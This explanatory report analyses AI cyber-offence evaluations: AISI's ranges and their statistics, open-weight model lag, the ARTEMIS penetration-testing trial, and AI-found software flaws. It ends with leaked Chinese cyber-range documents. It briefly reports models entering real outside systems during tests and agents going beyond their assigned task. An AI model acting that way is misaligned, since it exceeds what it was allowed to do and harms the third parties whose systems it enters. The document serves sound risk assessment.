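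Only that automated protection could react to an attack. The company had no security operations centre, the team that watches a network for signs of intrusion, and no person or AI system responded to incidents. AISI had also switched off a group of Windows protections, including one that isolates login secrets from the rest of the machine, because they worked badly with the range's virtual machines. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

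Each model began on a computer connected to the network, without a login for any of the company's Windows domains. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research systems but not how to do so. A run counted as solved when the model recovered the password hash (the scrambled form in which a computer stores a password) of the research domain's main administrator account. The model did not have to find or copy any research, keep its access or avoid detection. At Harbeck, the equivalent would be getting the administrator's credentials for the design department without taking the pump designs.

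AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards on all three models, so the scores do not show what a member of the public could do with the models.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its completed runs; a fault in the test infrastructure cut a twelfth short. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Zorz. GPT-6 Astra's took almost three times as long, at 42.6 hours, and cost about two and a half times as much, at $429.

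Press coverage focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some reports compared that time with the five months AISI had spent building the range, but *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that building a test and passing it are different tasks. A useful comparison would need human experts to attack the same network.

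The models' methods of breaking in may be more significant than their speed. They formed hypotheses about the protected services and designed experiments to test them. They also combined findings from several systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had never seen a model do this in its ranges. Earlier agents often had the facts they needed but kept investigating or stuck to a poor lead, a problem that GPT-6.2 Astra evidently overcame repeatedly on Zero Energy.

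AISI's staff set up the range's router wrongly, which helped the models by letting them make their connections look as if they came from inside the network. A model could then reach protected internal servers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Thesis9 reports that AISI regards the models as having started from "assumed compromise", as if an intruder already had a foothold. Zero Energy was therefore mostly another test of lateral movement. For the next version, AISI plans one starting point outside the network and another inside it, so that it can measure initial access separately.

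The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved Zero Energy, though AISI thinks it might have with more time, more tokens or different instructions. GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run that finished. Yet the two models were close on short tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the separate testing firm Irregular, gives GPT-5.6 Sol 94 per cent on individual network attack tasks and GPT-6 Astra 100 per cent. On finding and exploiting flaws, they scored 85 and 100 per cent. Here too, scores on short tasks were a poor guide to how the models performed on whole attacks.

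Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This appears to conflict with AISI's result, most likely because the two evaluators used different targets and defined "hardened" differently. Zero Energy had stronger controls than The Last Ones, but some of its protections were switched off and it had a faulty router. On tasks that required evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored only 52 per cent in Irregular's tests, one point above GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests on Zero Energy would not have shown this weakness well, because nobody was monitoring the network.

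OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, and AISI thinks its own results support the rating. One criterion is that a model, given only a general goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. AISI tested a pre-launch version. OpenAI told the Guardian that it then released the model with tighter safeguards and that it vets anyone who wants broader access for security work.

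AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide might improve them. That seems right for the models' skill at attacking this network. It is less clear for attacks on a real company, because the test had no security team, which made it easier, but its small network gave the models fewer ways in. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last much longer, and AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards this year.

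### What ten or twelve runs can prove

A model that finishes six of ten runs does not necessarily have a 60 per cent chance of success. If AISI ran it ten more times, it might finish four or eight. Statisticians deal with this by asking which true success rates could plausibly have produced the observed result. One common method, the Wilson interval, keeps every rate *p* for which the observed share of successes in *n* runs differs from *p* by no more than

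1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a true rate of 31.3 per cent and ten runs, the square root of 0.313 × 0.687 / 10 is about 0.147. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives 0.287, or 28.7 percentage points. Adding that to 31.3 gives 60, so 31.3 per cent is the lowest true rate that still fits six successes in ten. The highest is about 83 per cent, which gives 60 when its own margin is subtracted. The table applies this method to AISI's range results.

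| Range | Model | Runs completed | Plausible true rate | Tokens and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% | Up to 100 million; about $85 for a full run |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | Up to 100 million |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% | Up to 100 million |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | Up to 100 million |
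| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | Up to 100 million |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% | Median cost $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% | Median 73.1 million; median cost $168 |

A model can't complete a 32-step attack by luck, so even one success would have shown that Mythos Preview had the necessary skills. But ten runs are far too few to rank models that sometimes succeed. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty runs, chance alone would still produce a split of six to three, or a more uneven one, about 37 per cent of the time. The same holds for the newer version and GPT-5.5, which finished three runs, as the first version did. The better evidence that Mythos Preview improved between versions is that the newer one completed Cooling Tower, which the first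 had failed to complete.

AISI would need about 96 runs to estimate a success rate near 50 per cent to within ten points either way. At the price of a full run with Opus 4.6, that would cost about $8,200 for one model on one range, a modest sum for a government. The runs would also take about 1,440 hours of computing time at 15 hours each, or 3,840 hours at 40 hours each.

The Zero Energy results are much firmer. Even at the low end of its interval, GPT-6.2 Astra would solve this network three times in four. If GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run counted as a failure, its interval would widen to about 65 to 99 per cent, still well above anything in the older tests. But these intervals describe only repeated runs on the same network. All twelve successes on Zero Energy came from one building plan with one faulty router, so they are much weaker evidence of how the model would do on a second network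 of similar quality.

### How far open-weight models trail, and what they cost

Safeguards matter only while a developer controls access to the model, and developers don't control access to open-weight models. Users can often also undo the training that makes these models refuse harmful requests. Defenders therefore have until open-weight models match today's best models to prepare for intruders who can use those abilities without the developer's supervision.

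In July 2026, AISI put this lag at 4 to 7 months. It had measured 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The strongest open-weight model in the new tests was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. At all four difficulty levels of the narrow tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

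The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, a lag of five months. But on The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months before it and was not among the best closed models for cyber work. DeepSeek's model therefore lagged by more than seven months on long attacks, and the headline range for the lag fits GLM-5.2 better. AISI gives the results from its cyber ranges less weight because it has few ranges and many narrow tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular security skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

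The open-weight models were much cheaper at their makers' advertised prices, as the table shows. The costs per task cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Open-weight model | Closed model it matched on narrow tasks | Cost per task, open and closed | Cost of a 100-million-token range run, open and closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $6.12 and $15.17 | $46 and $85 |
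| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | $0.28 and $12.50 | $1.19 and $85 |

For the price of one full run with Opus 4.5, someone could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times. This is an advantage for anyone who wants to probe many targets using the narrow tasks, on which the two models are about equally good. It helps less with a long attack if the model keeps stalling at the same place. Actual costs may differ, because AISI did not use the makers' own services in its tests. A state service that runs the model on its own machines would pay for hardware and electricity instead of the advertised price.

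Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of these models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a narrow task, but AISI still completed its evaluation. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from either model and thinks it may have slightly underestimated their abilities.

A better harness might narrow the gap further. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a network, and only Claude Mythos finished. But Constantin's *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (2026) reports that a cheap harness then closed the gap. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk", and that both American and Chinese models already have meaningful offensive abilities. The company has an interest in this conclusion because it sells cyber services to the US government and calls for faster investment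 in them. Still, its finding about the harness agrees with research on penetration-testing agents. The report does not provide a new estimate of the lag in months.

AISI does not appear to have published a newer estimate by early December 2026, although it had planned to test another open-weight model, Kimi K3, after its expected release at the end of July. The July figure compares open-weight models with closed models from before Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that it is not a prediction of how soon open-weight models will repeat the jump that followed. If the lag stayed at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. One would match GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November, between March and June 2027.

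## Tests on live systems, and how a range differs from a real operation

Nearly all the targets described so far were built for practice or testing. A few researchers have instead let agents work, with the owner's permission, on networks that other people were using. In the most thorough of these trials, a team led from Stanford compared ten security professionals with several agents on the computer science networks of a large research university (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*).

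### The university trial

The network had about 8,000 machines, roughly 400 times as many as The Last Ones. They were spread across 12 subnets, seven open to the internet and five reachable only through the university's private connection. Most ran Unix-based systems, with some Windows machines and many small connected devices. The university scanned for known flaws every month, set deadlines for fixing them, and required intrusion detection on its riskier systems.

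Each participant began with an ordinary student's account. The professionals received $2,000 each and worked for up to ten hours over four days. They had to find weaknesses, prove them if they could do so safely, and report them.

Lin and colleagues built their own harness, ARTEMIS, for the trial. A supervisor model assigns tasks to sub-agents, as many as eight at a time in practice, and a separate component tries to confirm each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. One version used GPT-5 throughout. The other used a mix of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for the supervisor, and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted. A member of the research team watched every run and could stop it, while the university's IT staff watched the network.

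The researchers scored each valid flaw on how hard it was to detect (*D*), how hard it was to exploit (*E*), and how much damage it could do (*W*). *W* ranged from 1 point for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw. A participant who exploited the flaw earned

*D* + *E* + *W*,

and one who only confirmed that it was there earned

*D* − 0.2*E* + *W*.

A critical flaw rated 4 for detection and 5 for exploitation earns 4 + 5 + 8 = 17 points if exploited and 4 − 1 + 8 = 11 if only confirmed. The formula therefore rewards difficult attacks more than an ordinary penetration test would, and it deducts nothing for false reports. The table shows the top three participants and the other agents that reported anything.

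| Place out of 15 | Participant | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

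ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, but its lead over third place was only 5.2 points, less than the 8 points given for a critical rating. Each version ran once, so a second run could easily have changed the order. The difference in false reports is clearer. Of the professionals' 71 findings, 69 were valid, compared with 27 of the 41 submitted by the five agent set-ups in the table. Two other agents refused the work, and a third never got past early reconnaissance.

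The cheaper version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, against the roughly $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional, but it placed seventh. The version that placed second cost $59 an hour. Over ten hours, each valid finding cost about $66 with the second-place version and $30 with the cheaper one. The equivalent figure is $87 for a professional who earns $60 an hour and finds as much as the average participant did. None of these figures includes the cost of the people who supervised the agents or weeded out their false reports.

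Several of ARTEMIS's mistakes came from working without a screen. It reported that it had logged in with default passwords when the website had sent it back to the login page, which a person would have seen at once. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take over a Windows machine through a graphical control page, but ARTEMIS looked at the same page, reported two lesser problems and moved on. The lack of a screen also helped it once. The professionals gave up on an ageing server because their browsers would not load its control page, but both versions of ARTEMIS connected from the command line and broke in.

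The researchers later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each at least once. It evidently had the technical skill to exploit them but had not recognised where to look. Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern on practice machines, where agents with adequate tools often pursued the wrong leads.

The trial also suggests that puzzle scores may be an unreliable way to choose between harnesses. On a set of capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5 solved 48.6 per cent with ARTEMIS and 45.9 per cent with CyAgent, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. On the live network, ARTEMIS scored almost three times as much as CyAgent with the same model. A harness has much more to organise on a network of 8,000 machines than in a puzzle on one machine.

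The defenders were real IT staff, but they knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. Ten hours is also short, since most penetration tests last one or two weeks. On the other hand, all the models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-6.2 Astra would probably do much better.

### Trials and accidents in 2026

A more recent comparison still favours people, though it did not use a live network. *AI pentesting agents still lag behind human experts* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a study by the security firms NetSPI and Synack, which tested 22 agent set-ups on five web applications and compared them with 425 human assessments. The best agents were 23 percentage points behind the human testers, and none consistently matched them when working alone. Both firms sell penetration testing and benefit from a result that favours human testers.

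British officials have used models to look for weaknesses in the government's own systems. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), which the NCSC runs with the science ministry, held weekly events where its teams built their own tools around leading models, as it describes in *When AI Leaves the Lab*. The teams found more than 400 flaws in public code from nine departments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*. AISI describes in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* how it spent two weeks looking for configuration errors in its own cloud. These exercises tested only the search for weaknesses, which is one part of an intrusion.

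In 2026, models from several companies also entered real outside systems during tests, some of which were mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed a case on 21 July. In September, Anthropic described four of its own cases, with runs of about 10 to 34 hours, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. These were not planned experiments, so they give no success rate, but they are direct evidence that skills seen in tests can carry over to systems that were not prepared for testing.

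### Flaws in widely used software

Other teams have used models to search widely used software for zero-days. New flaws in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, are hard to find because experts have examined it for many years. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) quotes the security company AISLE, whose AI system found all twelve zero-days that OpenSSL announced on 27 January 2026. Across that release and an earlier one, the system found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws with 2025 numbers in the CVE list, the public register of known flaws.

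Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a very common database program, that attackers already knew about. Google's threat analysts had seen signs that someone was preparing to attack SQLite, but Techzine reports that they could not identify the flaw. Google Cloud believes this was the first time an AI agent directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw in the wild. According to a company spokesperson quoted by Dataconomy (2025), the agent finds and reproduces each flaw by itself, but a human expert checks the findings before Google reports them.

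Big Sleep and a related tool, CodeMender, now run daily on changes to the Chrome browser. In May 2026 they stopped more than 20 flaws from reaching users, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). The post also reports that two Chrome releases fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined. That total includes bugs that people and older tools found, so it doesn't show how many the models discovered.

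The largest set of checked findings comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on its work with about 50 partners. It reports that Claude Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 serious flaws in open-source software. Reviewers, almost all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them, confirmed 1,587 (90.6 per cent) as real, and agreed that 1,094 were serious. Separately, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

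By 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws found by all its Claude models. According to Anthropic (2026), outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. The company had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, 3,225 of them without an outside check. Maintainers had patched 629. The high confirmation rate may not hold for the rest of the list, because Anthropic sends the most serious findings for review first. The confirmed count also includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers see no reason to fix.

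*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Anthropic's claims with the company's own records. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent as serious. The dashboard then counted 421 patched flaws, but the detailed ledger showed only 202. Garrity also cites the maintainer of curl, a data-transfer program, who received five reported flaws and accepted one. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, and five reports are too few to judge thousands of others by. Still, the maintainers' ratings are a good reason to discount the headline totals for serious flaws, perhaps by nearly half.

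Even after such a discount, models have found far more real flaws than anyone needs to attack one company. But they found them by reading code undisturbed, where mistakes had no consequences. To break into Harbeck Pumps through one of these flaws, an intruder would need Harbeck to be running the affected version somewhere reachable, and would need an exploit that works there. Many of these flaws may never meet those conditions.

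### From a range to Harbeck Pumps

The table compares a typical range with the foreign intelligence service's operation. Its last column shows how far a forecaster would misjudge the danger to Harbeck if they knew only that a model completes a range in six of ten runs.

| | In most ranges | At Harbeck Pumps | The range makes a real intrusion look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The attacker starts inside | The service has to get in | Too easy |
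| Flaws | The designers planted a route | There may be no route, or dozens | Too easy or too hard |
| Defenders | Nobody responds | Staff can investigate and shut the intruder out | Too easy |
| Being noticed | No penalty | The service may lose its access and its tools | Too easy |
| Goal | One clear end point | "Find out how the water supply works" | Too easy |
| Time | Hours or days | Months or years | Too easy to sustain, sometimes too hard to begin |
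| Worth of what is taken | Not measured | Decides whether the work was worthwhile | More or less useful than it is |
| Political consequences | None | Exposure, charges, retaliation | Too likely |

### Getting in

A range that begins with a foothold leaves out a stage at which many attempts fail. How much this matters depends on how particular the attacker is. If the service must have Harbeck and has a 10 per cent chance of getting in, a model that always succeeds once inside still succeeds only one time in ten. But the analyst's list may contain 20 suppliers, any of which would do. With the same independent chance at each, the service gets into at least one with probability

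1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, or about 88 per cent.

Range results therefore exaggerate the danger to one named company more than the danger to a whole industry. The university trial was a little closer to a real operation, because seven of the subnets faced the internet and participants had to find their own way into machines. But they started with a valid student account, and the rules forbade deceiving staff or students. No test described here covered every step from an outsider's first email to a foothold.

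### Planted flaws and real ones

On a range with a planted route, an attack can always succeed. Harbeck may have no such route, so the range may make the job look too easy. The range may also make the job look too hard, because designers plant only a few weaknesses, while a working network collects them for years. The university's network was scanned monthly, yet all ten professionals found at least one critical flaw that gave them control of a machine. Together they found 49 different flaws, most of them noticed by only one or two people, so there were probably many more.

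Later tests have narrowed this gap more than any other. AISI's Zero Energy range has no planted attack path, but GPT-6.2 Astra found an attack path in every run. Irregular has gone further with a set of challenges on real software and hardware, without planted flaws or prepared routes. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top class. GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that difficulty for people is an imperfect guide to difficulty for a model.

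Some real networks are also better maintained than any of these ranges. Forecasts based on ranges therefore probably underestimate attackers' success against sprawling, neglected networks and overestimate it against small, well-maintained ones. Harbeck, which has 400 staff and perhaps two people looking after its computers, could have either kind of network.

### Defenders who respond

AISI's first ranges had no defenders, and Zero Energy had only automated protection. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) added AI defenders to measure how much an active defence matters. They ran an attacking agent on several simulated networks, first alone and then against defending agents that secured machines, watched for intrusions and responded. The attacker's success across the scenarios ranged from 41 to 100 per cent without defenders and from 0 to 55 per cent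 with them. On networks of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every target when alone and none against the best defensive arrangement. In a simulated company, the attacker still got in against defenders, but it took over 45 per cent fewer machines and progressed at a third of the speed.

These results probably overstate how much a defender would help at Harbeck. In one arrangement, the defending agent had full control of every machine, which few real security teams have. Some sessions lasted only 60 minutes, so delaying the attacker would have looked the same as stopping it. The research team includes companies that sell security AI and cyber ranges. The attacker was also weaker than the best models at the end of 2026, though better models would help the defenders too.

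In the simulated company, a smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger one, but it never changed the stolen passwords and it locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. Detecting an intruder helps Harbeck only if someone then responds correctly, so networks described as "defended" can have very different chances of withstanding an attack.

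### The price of being noticed

In a range, a failed run costs some money and the next one begins afresh. Suppose a model succeeds in 30 per cent of its runs and the attempts are independent. Over ten attempts it succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97, or about 97 per cent.

At Harbeck, a failed attempt may alert someone. If staff notice every failure and permanently shut the service out, it gets one attempt and its chance stays at 30 per cent. If they notice half of the failures, its chance over any number of attempts is

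0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46, or about 46 per cent.

The same model can therefore look nearly certain to succeed or more likely to fail than succeed, depending only on how often someone notices the attack. Being caught can also do more damage to an intelligence service than to a criminal, who can move to the next company. The service may have used the same tools against 30 other targets, and one alert engineer at Harbeck could expose all of those operations.

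Agents that learned from puzzles may be badly suited to live operations, which require restraint. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated password guessing is acceptable in a capture-the-flag task, while a tester on a production network has to hold back to keep the business running. An intruder also has to hold back to stay hidden. Irregular's evasion tasks come closest to testing this skill, but they narrow the gap between ranges and real operations only slightly, because failing a task still has no consequences for the model. Range results still greatly overstate how well an agent would perform for a state that needs secrecy, and overstate it less for an attacker who doesn't mind being detected.

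### Unclear goals

Most tests give the agent an exact definition of success. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing evaluations for measuring predefined goals, such as capturing a flag or reproducing a known exploit, in simplified settings. The intelligence service, by contrast, wants to understand a neighbour's water supply, and may not know whether the information it needs is in Harbeck's designs, its customers' letters or one sales manager's calendar.

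The university trial gave agents a fairly open goal, to find and report weaknesses, and most of them handled it badly. Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while the professionals kept finding weaknesses throughout their allotted time. ARTEMIS kept working, but it tended to report a finding and move on, where the best professionals would have used it to get deeper into the network. Conde and colleagues propose scoring such open-ended work by comparing everything an agent reports with a maintained list of the target's real flaws. This narrows the gap between a range and a real penetration test. Deciding which of Harbeck's files would interest a minister takes a different kind of judgement, which a person can still supply. The range is therefore most misleading about intrusions without any human direction, and much less so about those in which an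 officer reads the agent's reports and chooses the next task.

### Months of presence

GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, longer than any of Anthropic's accidental intrusions. A 90-day intrusion at Harbeck would last 2,160 hours, about 50 times as long. The agent wouldn't have to work the whole time, but it would have to keep its knowledge of the network up to date as staff changed passwords and replaced machines. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, reports that a review of 111 studies found agents losing track of passwords, open sessions and routes between one stage of an attack and the next. That weakness would matter more over three months. Later range runs are longer than earlier ones, but none described here tested whether an agent could keep its access.

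A range with a time or token limit also leaves out the advantages of patience. A state can let an agent continue past such a limit, and it can wait for a new flaw. Google notes that the fix for a flaw in Chrome can be public for weeks before most users receive it, which gives attackers time to work out what the flaw was. A service that fails to enter Harbeck in March may succeed in June because someone has published a fix and Harbeck has not installed it. So a short test may overstate an agent's ability to stay hidden for months and understate its chance of eventually getting in.

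### The worth of what is taken

AISI counts a run as complete when the model reaches the end of the attack route, but a spy's client pays for information. An agent could take over all of Harbeck's machines, return only files that are useless to the client, and still succeed by AISI's measure.

Range results can also understate the threat. A run that stalls halfway through a range counts as a failure, even if the model may already have reached something an attacker wants, such as the sales director's mailbox. Prosecutors allege that i-Soon's clients paid for each inbox individually. For an attacker with modest aims, the average number of completed steps may be a better guide than the share of completed runs.

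Models may also raise the value of what an intruder takes. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, used chains of agents to examine company source code that intruders had stolen. It found more than 100 verified, high-severity flaws in two days, according to Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*. A thief with a similar tool could search the same code for flaws. If Harbeck's control software were among the stolen files, the theft could quickly lead to attacks on the water utilities that use it. None of the range tests described here measures whether the data a model took was valuable.

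### Political consequences

A government may be able to break into Harbeck and still decide against it. Discovery might bring criminal charges, as it did for i-Soon's employees, spoil a trade negotiation, or provoke an attack in return. A forecaster who estimates the number of intrusions directly from a range's success rate will therefore tend to predict too many. The error is probably small for ordinary espionage, which governments carry out all the time, and large for sabotage in peacetime.

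Agents also add the risk that they will go beyond their task, which their operators may find hard to judge. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recorded agents that did this. It has no consequences in a range, but in a real operation an agent sent to copy Harbeck's designs might follow the firm's trusted connection into a water utility. The utility's staff could not know that the service had wanted only documents, and their government might reasonably take the intrusion for preparation to stop the pumps.

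## Leaked and public documents on state cyber ranges

Unlike the research ranges described so far, whose results are published, government ranges are mostly secret, and the fullest account of one comes from a leak. In February 2026, The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors’ critical infrastructure* described files from Expedition Cloud, a Chinese platform where hackers practise on copies of foreign networks. *Critical strike*, an earlier post on the specialist blog NetAskari, examined the client's leaked written requirements and network plans, which date from around 2021.

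### Expedition Cloud

The files seem to have leaked by accident. Malware had infected a computer that one of the platform's developers shared with his wife, and material from it ended up on a publicly accessible file server. The server held the couple's personal files as well as the project's source code, manuals and work reports. Unlike the i-Soon files, which a whistleblower may have selected, these do not appear to have been chosen for release, but they cover only what one developer had on his computer.

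Independent experts told The Record that they were highly confident that the files were authentic because of the volume, complexity and variety of the technical documents. The cache includes small software patches and realistic debugging work, which a forger would have found tedious to invent. NetAskari found that some of the servers listed in the documents were still running in China. The IP address of one of these servers had once hosted a domain run by the Sichuan police. The client's brief is harder to verify because it consists of photographs of paper pages with no letterhead or signature.

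The developer worked for CyberPeace, a security company from Nanjing that already specialised in ranges. EqualOcean's *CyberPeace China Raises CNY 135 Mn in Series B* (2020) reports that investors put the equivalent of about $20 million into the company in December 2020, shortly before the design work. CyberPeace advertises its links to the Chinese government and military on its website. It did not answer The Record's questions.

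The client wanted a platform for 300 users, with a library of templates for building target networks. According to The Record, the templates were to reproduce the real networks of China's "main operational opponents" around the South China Sea and in Indochina. That wording would cover countries such as Vietnam and the Philippines, though The Record names none. The templates were to include networks used in power, energy transmission and transport, as well as smart-home systems.

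Two teams take part in an exercise. The reconnaissance group maps the copied network, identifying its systems, which of them are exposed, and possible entry points. The attack group then chooses an entry point and a route through the network, and carries out the operation. Because the network comes from a template, staff can rebuild it and repeat the scenario with another team.

The Record found no specified role for defenders, but NetAskari found "red/blue team confrontations" in a list of the platform's uses, and blue teams are defenders. The platform could therefore probably host an exercise with defenders, but the documents on evaluation mostly cover the reconnaissance and attack groups.

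The platform records network traffic, system activity and the operators' decisions in enough detail to replay the whole operation. Analysts can then compare teams, or repeated runs by one team, to see which methods worked best. According to The Record, the logs are the main product of an exercise, ahead of any skill the operators gain.

### What the files leave open

The files do not show who ordered the platform. NetAskari names the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, partly because the cache contains a contact list for one of the ministry's research departments. The experts who spoke to The Record thought that a military unit or a regional bureau of either of China's security ministries could have commissioned it, and that CyberPeace might have sold it to several customers. They saw no plausible explanation that did not involve the Chinese state. Dakota Cary, a China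 specialist at the security company SentinelOne, acknowledged that the purchase order is missing but argued that CyberPeace had clearly built the platform for a state customer. The contact list is fair evidence of police involvement, but it cannot show who used the finished platform.

The documents also give no specific objectives for the missions. An exercise on a copied power network might aim to steal documents or to cause a blackout. The documents mention "weapon images", which appear to be ready-made attacker workstations, but give no operational detail about custom hacking tools. The Record does not link any real intrusion to an exercise on the platform.

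The files also do not show an AI system carrying out attacks. CyberPeace designed the platform around 2021, before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so its planners are very unlikely to have had today's language-model agents in mind. The files contain little information about what its users may have added since.

China denies hacking other countries. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, rejected a British accusation against Chinese companies by saying that Beijing "stands against hacking and fights such activities in accordance with the law". The Chinese embassy in London did not respond to questions about the cache. Practising on a range is not an intrusion, so the files do not directly disprove the denial. But a government would have little reason to build copies of its neighbours' power networks for attack teams if it had no plans to attack those networks.

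### Training and rehearsal

Rehearsal prepares people for one operation, unlike training, which improves their general skills. A hacker in training might attack an invented factory to learn how industrial networks fit together. Rehearsing an attack on Harbeck Pumps would require a copy of the company's network, including its software versions, its internal barriers and the server that holds the pump designs.

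*Leaked Russian Cyber-Operations Training Materials* (Schneier, 2026) discusses university records from a Russian leak that is mostly about training. The records describe a regular path from university recruitment into military cyber service, including the military intelligence agency GRU. Expedition Cloud's templates, by contrast, concern particular targets.

Allar Vallaots, chief operating officer of the Estonian range CR14, concluded that the Chinese users "are rehearsing here more than training". Vallaots based this on the strict separation between the platform's internal control systems and its simulated outside world, which suggested classified material or operational tools. This is only moderate evidence, because a secret training school might use the same separation, and NetAskari's list of uses includes individual and team training. The templates of opponents' networks are a better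 reason to think rehearsal was part of the plan.

Rehearsal could shorten the time an intruder spends in the real network. In a scenario Cary described, hackers break in, map the network and leave. Colleagues build a copy, and the operators practise on it until they know which devices they will meet and how to move between them. They return later and work quickly.

Suppose the intelligence service would need 40 hours inside Harbeck to find the pump designs, with a 2 per cent chance each hour that someone notices. Its chance of staying unnoticed is

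0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45, or about 45 per cent.

If it instead spends 10 hours mapping the network and, after rehearsing, needs only 10 more, the chance rises to

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67, or about 67 per cent.

These numbers are invented, but the hackers benefit only if the mapping takes less time, or attracts less notice, than the exploration it replaces. The copy also has to be accurate when they return, and Harbeck may have replaced half its servers by then.

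Rehearsal matters more for sabotage than for theft, because a saboteur who wants to stop a pump at a chosen moment may get only one attempt, while a spy who opens the wrong folder can try another. In *Not Out of Control*, Herpig (2026) found that no Chinese campaign has been shown to aim at disrupting foreign critical infrastructure, although Chinese groups have held access to power, water and transport systems for years. Herpig thinks restraint partly explains this, but adds that some of the access may not be enough to cause disruption. With a good copy of the target, a state could test whether its access is enough without touching the real system.

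### China's other ranges

Expedition Cloud is part of a large Chinese programme to build cyber ranges. Before joining SentinelOne, Cary surveyed these ranges for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. *Downrange* (Cary, 2022) found that 19 of China's 34 provinces had built ranges or were building them, and examined five ranges with ties to the military or security services.

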